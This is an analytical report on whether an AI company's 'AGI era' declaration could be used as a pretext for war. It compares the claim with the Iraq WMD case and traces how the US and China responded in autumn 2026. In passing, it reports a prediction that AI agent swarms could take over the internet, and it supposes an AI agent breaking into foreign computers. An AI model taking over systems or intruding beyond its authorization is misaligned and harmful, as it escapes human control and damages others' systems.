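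Sources disagree about why Saddam did not do more to prove that the weapons were gone. Duelfer told the US Senate that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons, RFE/RL reported. War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War’s Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* draws on later historical research to conclude that Saddam did not use ambiguity to deter Iran. It traces the claim that he did partly to his interrogation by the FBI and partly to an Iraqi general who spoke of "deterrence by doubt".

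Iraq had formally denied having the weapons, but few governments trusted the denial, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, obstructed inspectors and left gaps in its declarations to the UN. American leaders could present missing records as a sign of hidden weapons. Doubt became a reason to act, because the US national security strategy of 2002 had already argued that a sufficiently grave threat could justify action even when it was uncertain when and where an enemy would attack.

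The case persuaded the audiences whose approval the two governments most needed. The US Congress authorised force in October 2002, and the British House of Commons voted for war in March 2003. Abroad, France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion, and the Security Council could not agree on whether force was justified, as the Stanley Center notes. The United States and Britain argued that earlier resolutions on Iraq already allowed the use of force. In a September 2003 speech quoted in *When is it right to fight?*, Annan called the logic of acting without the Council's agreement "a fundamental challenge to the principles" on which world peace had rested since 1945.

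### Which features an AGI declaration shares

The table compares the features that made the case against Iraq usable with those of a declaration by an American or Chinese company.

| Feature | Iraq | Company's declaration of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Previous use of the feared weapon | Yes, chemical weapons in the 1980s | No |
| Legal duty to disarm and prove it | Yes, under Security Council resolutions | No |
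| Doubt that outsiders could not settle | Yes | Yes |
| Harm that the public could easily picture | Yes, poison gas and a nuclear explosion | Only partly, for example hacking |
| Target much weaker than the attacker | Yes | Not if the attacker is China or the United States |
| Open claim to have the feared thing | No, Iraq denied it | Yes |

Iraq's duty to disarm was probably the most useful of these features. It let the United States demand that Iraq prove it had no weapons, and treat any failure to do so as evidence of guilt. OpenAI has no comparable duty to prove that it lacks AGI. A treaty limiting advanced AI would change this, and a careless boast could become evidence of a violation. A treaty meant to keep the peace might make declarations more useful as excuses for war, unless it provided inspectors whom both sides trusted.

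The target's reputation also matters. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Israel called its strikes "preventive", according to DT Next. In April, the State Department's legal adviser defended the American strikes as self-defence, citing decades of Iranian aggression (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen describe a broad consensus among international lawyers that the operation was unlawful (*The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, Just Security, 2026). Yet many Western governments reacted mildly or supported it. Germany's chancellor said it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies".

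Shany and Cohen think this was partly because Iran had killed thousands of protesters in January and threatened its neighbours, so some governments may have seen the attack as illegal but legitimate. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply by other scholars, calls the attack a war of aggression. In March the Security Council passed a resolution that demanded Iran stop attacking the Gulf states but did not mention the American or Israeli strikes (Khaleej Times, *UN Security Council passes resolution demanding Iran halt attacks on Gulf states*, 2026). The American veto explains some of this silence, but the United States also had a veto in 1981 and voted to condemn Israel.

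An attacker with a weak excuse may therefore face milder consequences than at the time of Osirak, at least when the target has few allies. A declaration of AGI would not by itself turn the United States or China into such a target. An executive who welcomes reporters to the "AGI era" also makes no threat, whereas Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades and commanded missiles and armed proxies.

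### Quoting a boast against its maker

A company's boast does have one advantage over the evidence against Iraq, because it comes from the accused side. Colin Powell had to rely on intercepted calls, satellite photographs and defectors, all of which critics could challenge. A government citing a declaration of AGI could quote a public statement without revealing any spies. The company could not easily reply that it had exaggerated, because that could alarm its investors. The accuser could also quote OpenAI's rating of Astra's hacking abilities and its executives' warnings about superintelligence. Someone who knew nothing about definitions of AGI might take these statements as a confession.

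A government that cited a company's declaration of AGI as a reason for war would seem to admit that its rival was ahead. Chinese leaders, for example, would be telling their citizens that an American company had built AGI first, and telling their soldiers that they were about to fight a country with a decisive new technology. The excuse would have force only if AGI really were decisive, in which case an attack would look suicidal.

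The accuser could avoid some of this embarrassment by accusing the company of recklessness. It could say that an American company claimed to have built something it might not be able to control, without conceding that the claim was true or that the accuser's own companies were behind. Politicians also sometimes find it useful to admit weakness. Some Americans cited Khrushchev's missile boasts to argue for more missiles, though it is easier to persuade voters to fund weapons than to support an attack on a nuclear power.

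A government that cites a foreign company's AGI claim to justify war may seem to admit weakness. This risk is smallest when the accuser is clearly stronger, as the United States was when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Washington could cite an AGI claim by a company in a small, hostile country without suggesting that America had fallen behind. It could even cite a Chinese company's claim and say that China was catching up.

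Once a war had begun, a company's statements about military customers would probably be more useful to an attacker than any claim about AGI, such as "Welcome to the AGI era". Under the laws of war, a data centre can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. An attacker's lawyers would therefore look first for a contract with the armed forces, or a press release announcing one. Moffet and Travers stress that an attack may still be unlawful if the building also serves hospitals or water supplies.

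## How governments responded to the September 2026 statement

In the three months after Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, the American and Chinese governments argued publicly about AI, agreed on a channel for discussing it and drew up new rules on exporting it. China replied to several American statements about AI, but apparently not to Brockman's.

### Which American statements drew a Chinese reply

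News of the claim reached China within hours. On the morning of 4 September, ifeng's *GPT-6 Astra上线，AGI时代真到来了吗？* (2026) ("GPT-6 Astra is out. Has the AGI era really arrived?") called "Welcome to the AGI era" a rather exaggerated description of the model. The next day, Sina's *GPT-6发布，OpenAI总裁布罗克曼自信放话“欢迎来到AGI时代* (2026) reported that OpenAI itself had announced the milestone, which was more than Brockman had said. On 15 September, Sina's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026) reported that Brockman had repeated the claim to the investment firm a16z.

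Searches in English and Chinese found this kind of coverage in the technology press, but no response to the AGI claim from China's foreign ministry or state media. The searches could have missed a brief comment. They also did not cover Chinese military writers or the governments of Russia, the European Union and America's allies, any of whom may have responded.

The table compares Brockman's claim with other American statements from the same two weeks.

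| American statement | Date | Reply from the Chinese government or state media |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman says AGI has arrived | 3 September | None found |
| Three US security agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models | Week of 7 September | The commerce ministry calls the accusation groundless |
| Dario Amodei urges a slowdown and continued chip restrictions | 12 September | *Global Times* editorial on 13 September, foreign ministry on 14 September |
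| Sam Altman and Elon Musk also call for a slowdown | 12–13 September | Foreign ministry on 14 and 15 September |
| Brockman repeats his claim | Reported 15 September | None found |

Chinese commentators did discuss whether Astra was AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?") treated Brockman's remark that AGI had become a spiritual concept as the key to the affair. The article accepted that Astra was a real advance but questioned its reliability. Astra could work alone for about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes with an 80% success rate.

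Huxiu also argued that AGI could not have arrived because experts still disagreed about it. This argument is weak, since people who define AGI differently could keep disagreeing whatever a system did. The point about reliability is more useful to a government, because an army would not give an important job to a system that fails half the time.

### Amodei's essay and Beijing's replies

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, he predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He thought America and other countries would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI, and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and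 chipmaking equipment to China. He also said that slowing down worldwide would require China's cooperation.

The next day, an editorial in the state-run newspaper *Global Times* said the essay appeared to be about global security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", and called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

On Monday 14 September a Reuters reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, about the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's view of China. Guo replied that AI affected the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should help make it open and inclusive. He said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt AI governance and served nobody's interest. He did not name Amodei or mention chips.

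Xinhua, the state news agency, gave different accounts in English and Chinese of what prompted the foreign ministry's comments. *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), written for foreign readers, named Amodei, Altman and Musk and mentioned Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. The Chinese report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Cao and Wu, 2026), named only Altman and Musk. In both versions, the ministry was responding partly to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, 11 days after OpenAI's president had said that AGI was here, but neither version mentioned AGI.

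The ministry gave a fuller answer on 15 September, after a Bloomberg reporter asked how China judged the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. According to Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), Guo said that China had noted recent remarks by people in the American AI industry, and that the faster the technology advanced, the more precisely governments had to regulate it and the sooner they needed measures to keep it under control. Guo pointed to version 3.0 of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published the day before, and said that a few countries or companies could not produce an effective solution alone. China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum.

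The phrase "recent remarks" could include Brockman's. But the reporter had asked about the slowdown and biological weapons, and Guo answered by discussing safety and regulation, without addressing whether any company had built AGI.

### Why Beijing answered Amodei

Amodei proposed a policy that would hurt Chinese companies. If Washington followed his advice, Chinese laboratories would continue to have trouble buying the best chips. Brockman described a product, which Chinese officials could ignore without losing anything. The quotations from the *Global Times* editorial support this explanation, because in them the newspaper objects to "containment" and not to Amodei's account of what AI can do.

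The commerce ministry's reply to a US advisory earlier that month fits the same pattern. In the advisory, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The ministry said that many AI companies used distillation and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". Like Amodei's essay, the advisory could have led to new restrictions on China.

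Altman and Musk are a harder case because they reportedly appealed to AI companies in general. Chinese officials may still have seen a threat in their appeal. BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, a summary of a Guardian article, says that the research firm Omdia believes Beijing regards the calls as an attempt to secure an American advantage. A pause while one side has more and better chips would tend to preserve that side's lead. Speaking to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

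The ministry may have said nothing about AGI simply because the reporters whose questions it answered had asked about something else. Guo might also have commented on Brockman's claim if Reuters had asked whether China believed it. This would not explain the silence of *Global Times*, which chooses the subjects of its own editorials. It attacked Amodei's essay within a day, but the searches found no editorial on AGI in the nine days between Brockman's claim and that essay.

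Amodei's essay also differed from Brockman's claim in that it named China as a danger, proposed restrictions, predicted a disaster and appeared less than two weeks before a summit between the American and Chinese presidents. One comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered most. But Chinese officials were willing to argue publicly with American AI executives that month, so their silence about Brockman was not part of a general refusal to comment on such executives' statements.

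### AI at the Trump–Xi summit

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September, three weeks after the Astra launch, with AI on the agenda. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This might help if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into Chinese computers and Beijing needed to know whether the US government had ordered it.

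The two governments had arranged both their September meeting and the talks on AI months before Brockman's claim. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* records that, at a state dinner in Beijing on 14 May, Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September. On 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo said that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Specialists were already debating the value of the new arrangements. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain, while Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) said the May meeting had made the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic.

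The September summit added to the May agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments confirmed the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The article described no major breakthroughs, but analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

American officials played down the Trump-Xi summit's results on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump wanted to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and Xi said that AI should remain "under human control". If the two leaders had believed that one side had just gained a decisive weapon, they would probably have said more about it, though not necessarily to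 reporters.

### What Washington did about Astra

The US government had seen Astra before the public did. According to Constantin, Brockman told reporters that officials had reviewed the model and requested no changes. Companies submit to this review voluntarily, and its rules state that it is not a system of advance permission. Even so, a foreign government could easily have taken the outcome for official approval of the model, or even of the claim about AGI. Constantin adds that the European Commission can use its own evaluation powers only once a model is on the market.

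The review was therefore far from an official finding that AGI existed, but American officials may still have learned a good deal from it about what Astra could do. Chinese officials, if worried, could have asked about the model in private or watched how the US government behaved. A government that had just confirmed a decisive advantage might be expected to restrict the system or take it over. The US government instead let OpenAI sell Astra, although the public version refuses the most advanced hacking tasks.

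In his public comments that month, Trump described AI as a race that was still under way. On 13 September he played down calls for the government to slow AI development, said that the United States was ahead of China and added that "whoever wins AI, wins", ABC News reported. Brockman, the president of an American company, had said ten days earlier that the race's main goal had been reached, and Trump might have announced an American victory if he had accepted that claim.

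On 29 September, Trump ordered federal documents to call AI "super intelligence", inaugurating an "era of super intelligence". According to The Korea Times, he thought the new name was "much more accurate" because the word "artificial" made the technology sound "fake". That reason does not link the order to Brockman's "AGI era", despite the similar wording. The White House said Xi had agreed at the summit to use the new term as well, which was the closest the two governments came in these months to adopting a shared label for advanced AI.

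On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House saw AI partly as a security matter. But by then the administration had many reasons unrelated to AGI to see it that way, including accusations of copying against Chinese developers and a public argument about whether AI could get out of control.

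### The export rules of October and November

China then proposed new controls, and the United States imposed one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a Chinese proposal of 16 October to control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule covers companies that use such chips remotely without importing them.

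The dates alone do not show that Brockman's statement led to either measure. Governments changed their AI policies so often in 2026 that some new restriction would have followed almost any announcement within three months. Evidence of a connection would be an official citing the claim, or a draft of the rules that changed after 3 September because of it.

The United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and the American rule about renting them abroad continues that policy. The Chinese proposal is harder to interpret. A government might want to keep its best technology at home because it had concluded that AI was about to become decisive, but it might also be preparing for trade negotiations or responding to American controls with its own.

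In late November OpenAI proposed limits on AI, and in early December American agencies were confused over the term "super intelligence". Neither event made 3 September an official date.

### Whether China's leaders treat AGI as a goal

There is some evidence that Chinese leaders are interested in AGI, which makes Beijing's silence more significant than it would otherwise be. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior decision-making body, called for officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. Beijing's city government published measures to promote it the following month. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, had proposed that China give AGI the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites. In February 2025 Xi met business leaders, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang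 Wenfeng, who openly says the company's aim is AGI.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from what the government funds and measures. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials could meet those targets with many useful but limited systems and no AGI. The Politburo's phrase from April 2023 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Chinese term need not mean AGI and officials had just watched ChatGPT become famous.

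Chinese companies also have little influence over what counts as AGI. Huxiu compares four definitions, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the researcher François Chollet, and notes that Chinese developers took no part in setting the standard even as their models caught up quickly. A government has little reason to welcome a standard that foreign companies set and can change.

It seems most plausible that China's leaders want very capable AI and care much less about when somebody calls it AGI. A foreign declaration would then alarm them less, but they would still care about the technology. ABC News reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Such officials would probably pay attention to Astra's hacking ability even if they thought Brockman's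 label was silly.

### How each reading fared

So far, the evidence suggests that the statement has not become a marker to which governments on more than one side tie their measures. The American and Chinese governments both acted on AI that autumn, but their talks had begun in May, and they gave other reasons for their later measures. This might have been expected, since the statement was hedged and several others could also be called the declaration of AGI. However, only three months have passed, and a politician may still find the date useful.

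A declaration could also make conflict more likely by giving a rival a motive or an excuse to attack. A motive should have led to military alerts, sabotage or a sudden increase in intelligence work. In public, the two governments instead agreed to improve their military crisis communications. An alarmed government would also want its companies to copy a rival's models, but the distillation by Chinese developers that the American agencies complained about had already taken place, so it was not a response to a claim made only days before.

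A government's public calm is weak evidence that it is not secretly alarmed, because a government planning to sabotage a rival's data centres would have good reason to say nothing. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the claim had seriously alarmed Chinese leaders, and that they would stay silent 60% of the time if it had and 90% of the time if it had not. Their silence should then lower an observer's estimate only from 10% to about 7%. These figures are illustrative, but with any reasonable figures, silence alone would not establish whether the leaders were alarmed.

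If the claim had served as an excuse, officials would have quoted it to justify threats or force. China's commerce ministry could have done so when it accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI, since an American executive had just said that his company had reached AGI first. The Associated Press's account of the ministry's complaint includes no mention of his claim. Beijing was then preparing for Xi's first state visit to the United States in 11 years, and CSIS had judged in May that it wanted to head off new tariffs and export controls. A government in that position is not looking for an excuse to fight, so the autumn of 2026 was a poor test of how a government that wanted a conflict would use such a claim.

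If governments had dismissed the claim as marketing, we would expect little response beyond commentary, and that is what the searches found. Coverage in the Chinese technology press also fits this explanation. TMTPost connected OpenAI's talk of AGI with the competition for capital. In Europe, The Next Web made a similar connection, noting that cheaper Chinese models were already affecting arguments about what OpenAI and Anthropic were worth. But journalists' scepticism does not prove that officials shared it. Chinese leaders might also have kept quiet because they did not want to advertise an American success, or because they do not generally comment on foreign companies' product launches.

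Governments were likely to respond calmly whatever they think about AGI, partly because the claim was hedged and was in part a guess about how history would see it. ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes Brockman as expecting people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to "about this time". It would be awkward for a foreign ministry to confirm, deny or protest against such a prediction.

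Outsiders could also test Astra. OpenAI announced that within days it would sell access to the model to subscribers and through its own programming interface, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, but if the American agencies were right about distillation, Chinese developers knew how to get large numbers of answers from American models. Chinese analysts could probably have judged within a few weeks how useful Astra was for most purposes, though they could not have tested the hacking abilities that OpenAI reserved for trusted testers.

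The narrow gap between American and Chinese AI also mattered. ABC News reported that Chinese models were as capable as American ones by some measures, and often cheaper. A government whose own companies are a few months behind can expect to have a system like Astra soon, so it has little reason to take a desperate risk. It might react very differently to a claim about a secret system that it could not test and had no prospect of matching.

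Finally, the claim came from the country that was already ahead, so the events of September 2026 give no direct evidence of how Washington would respond if a Chinese company claimed to have overtaken the United States.
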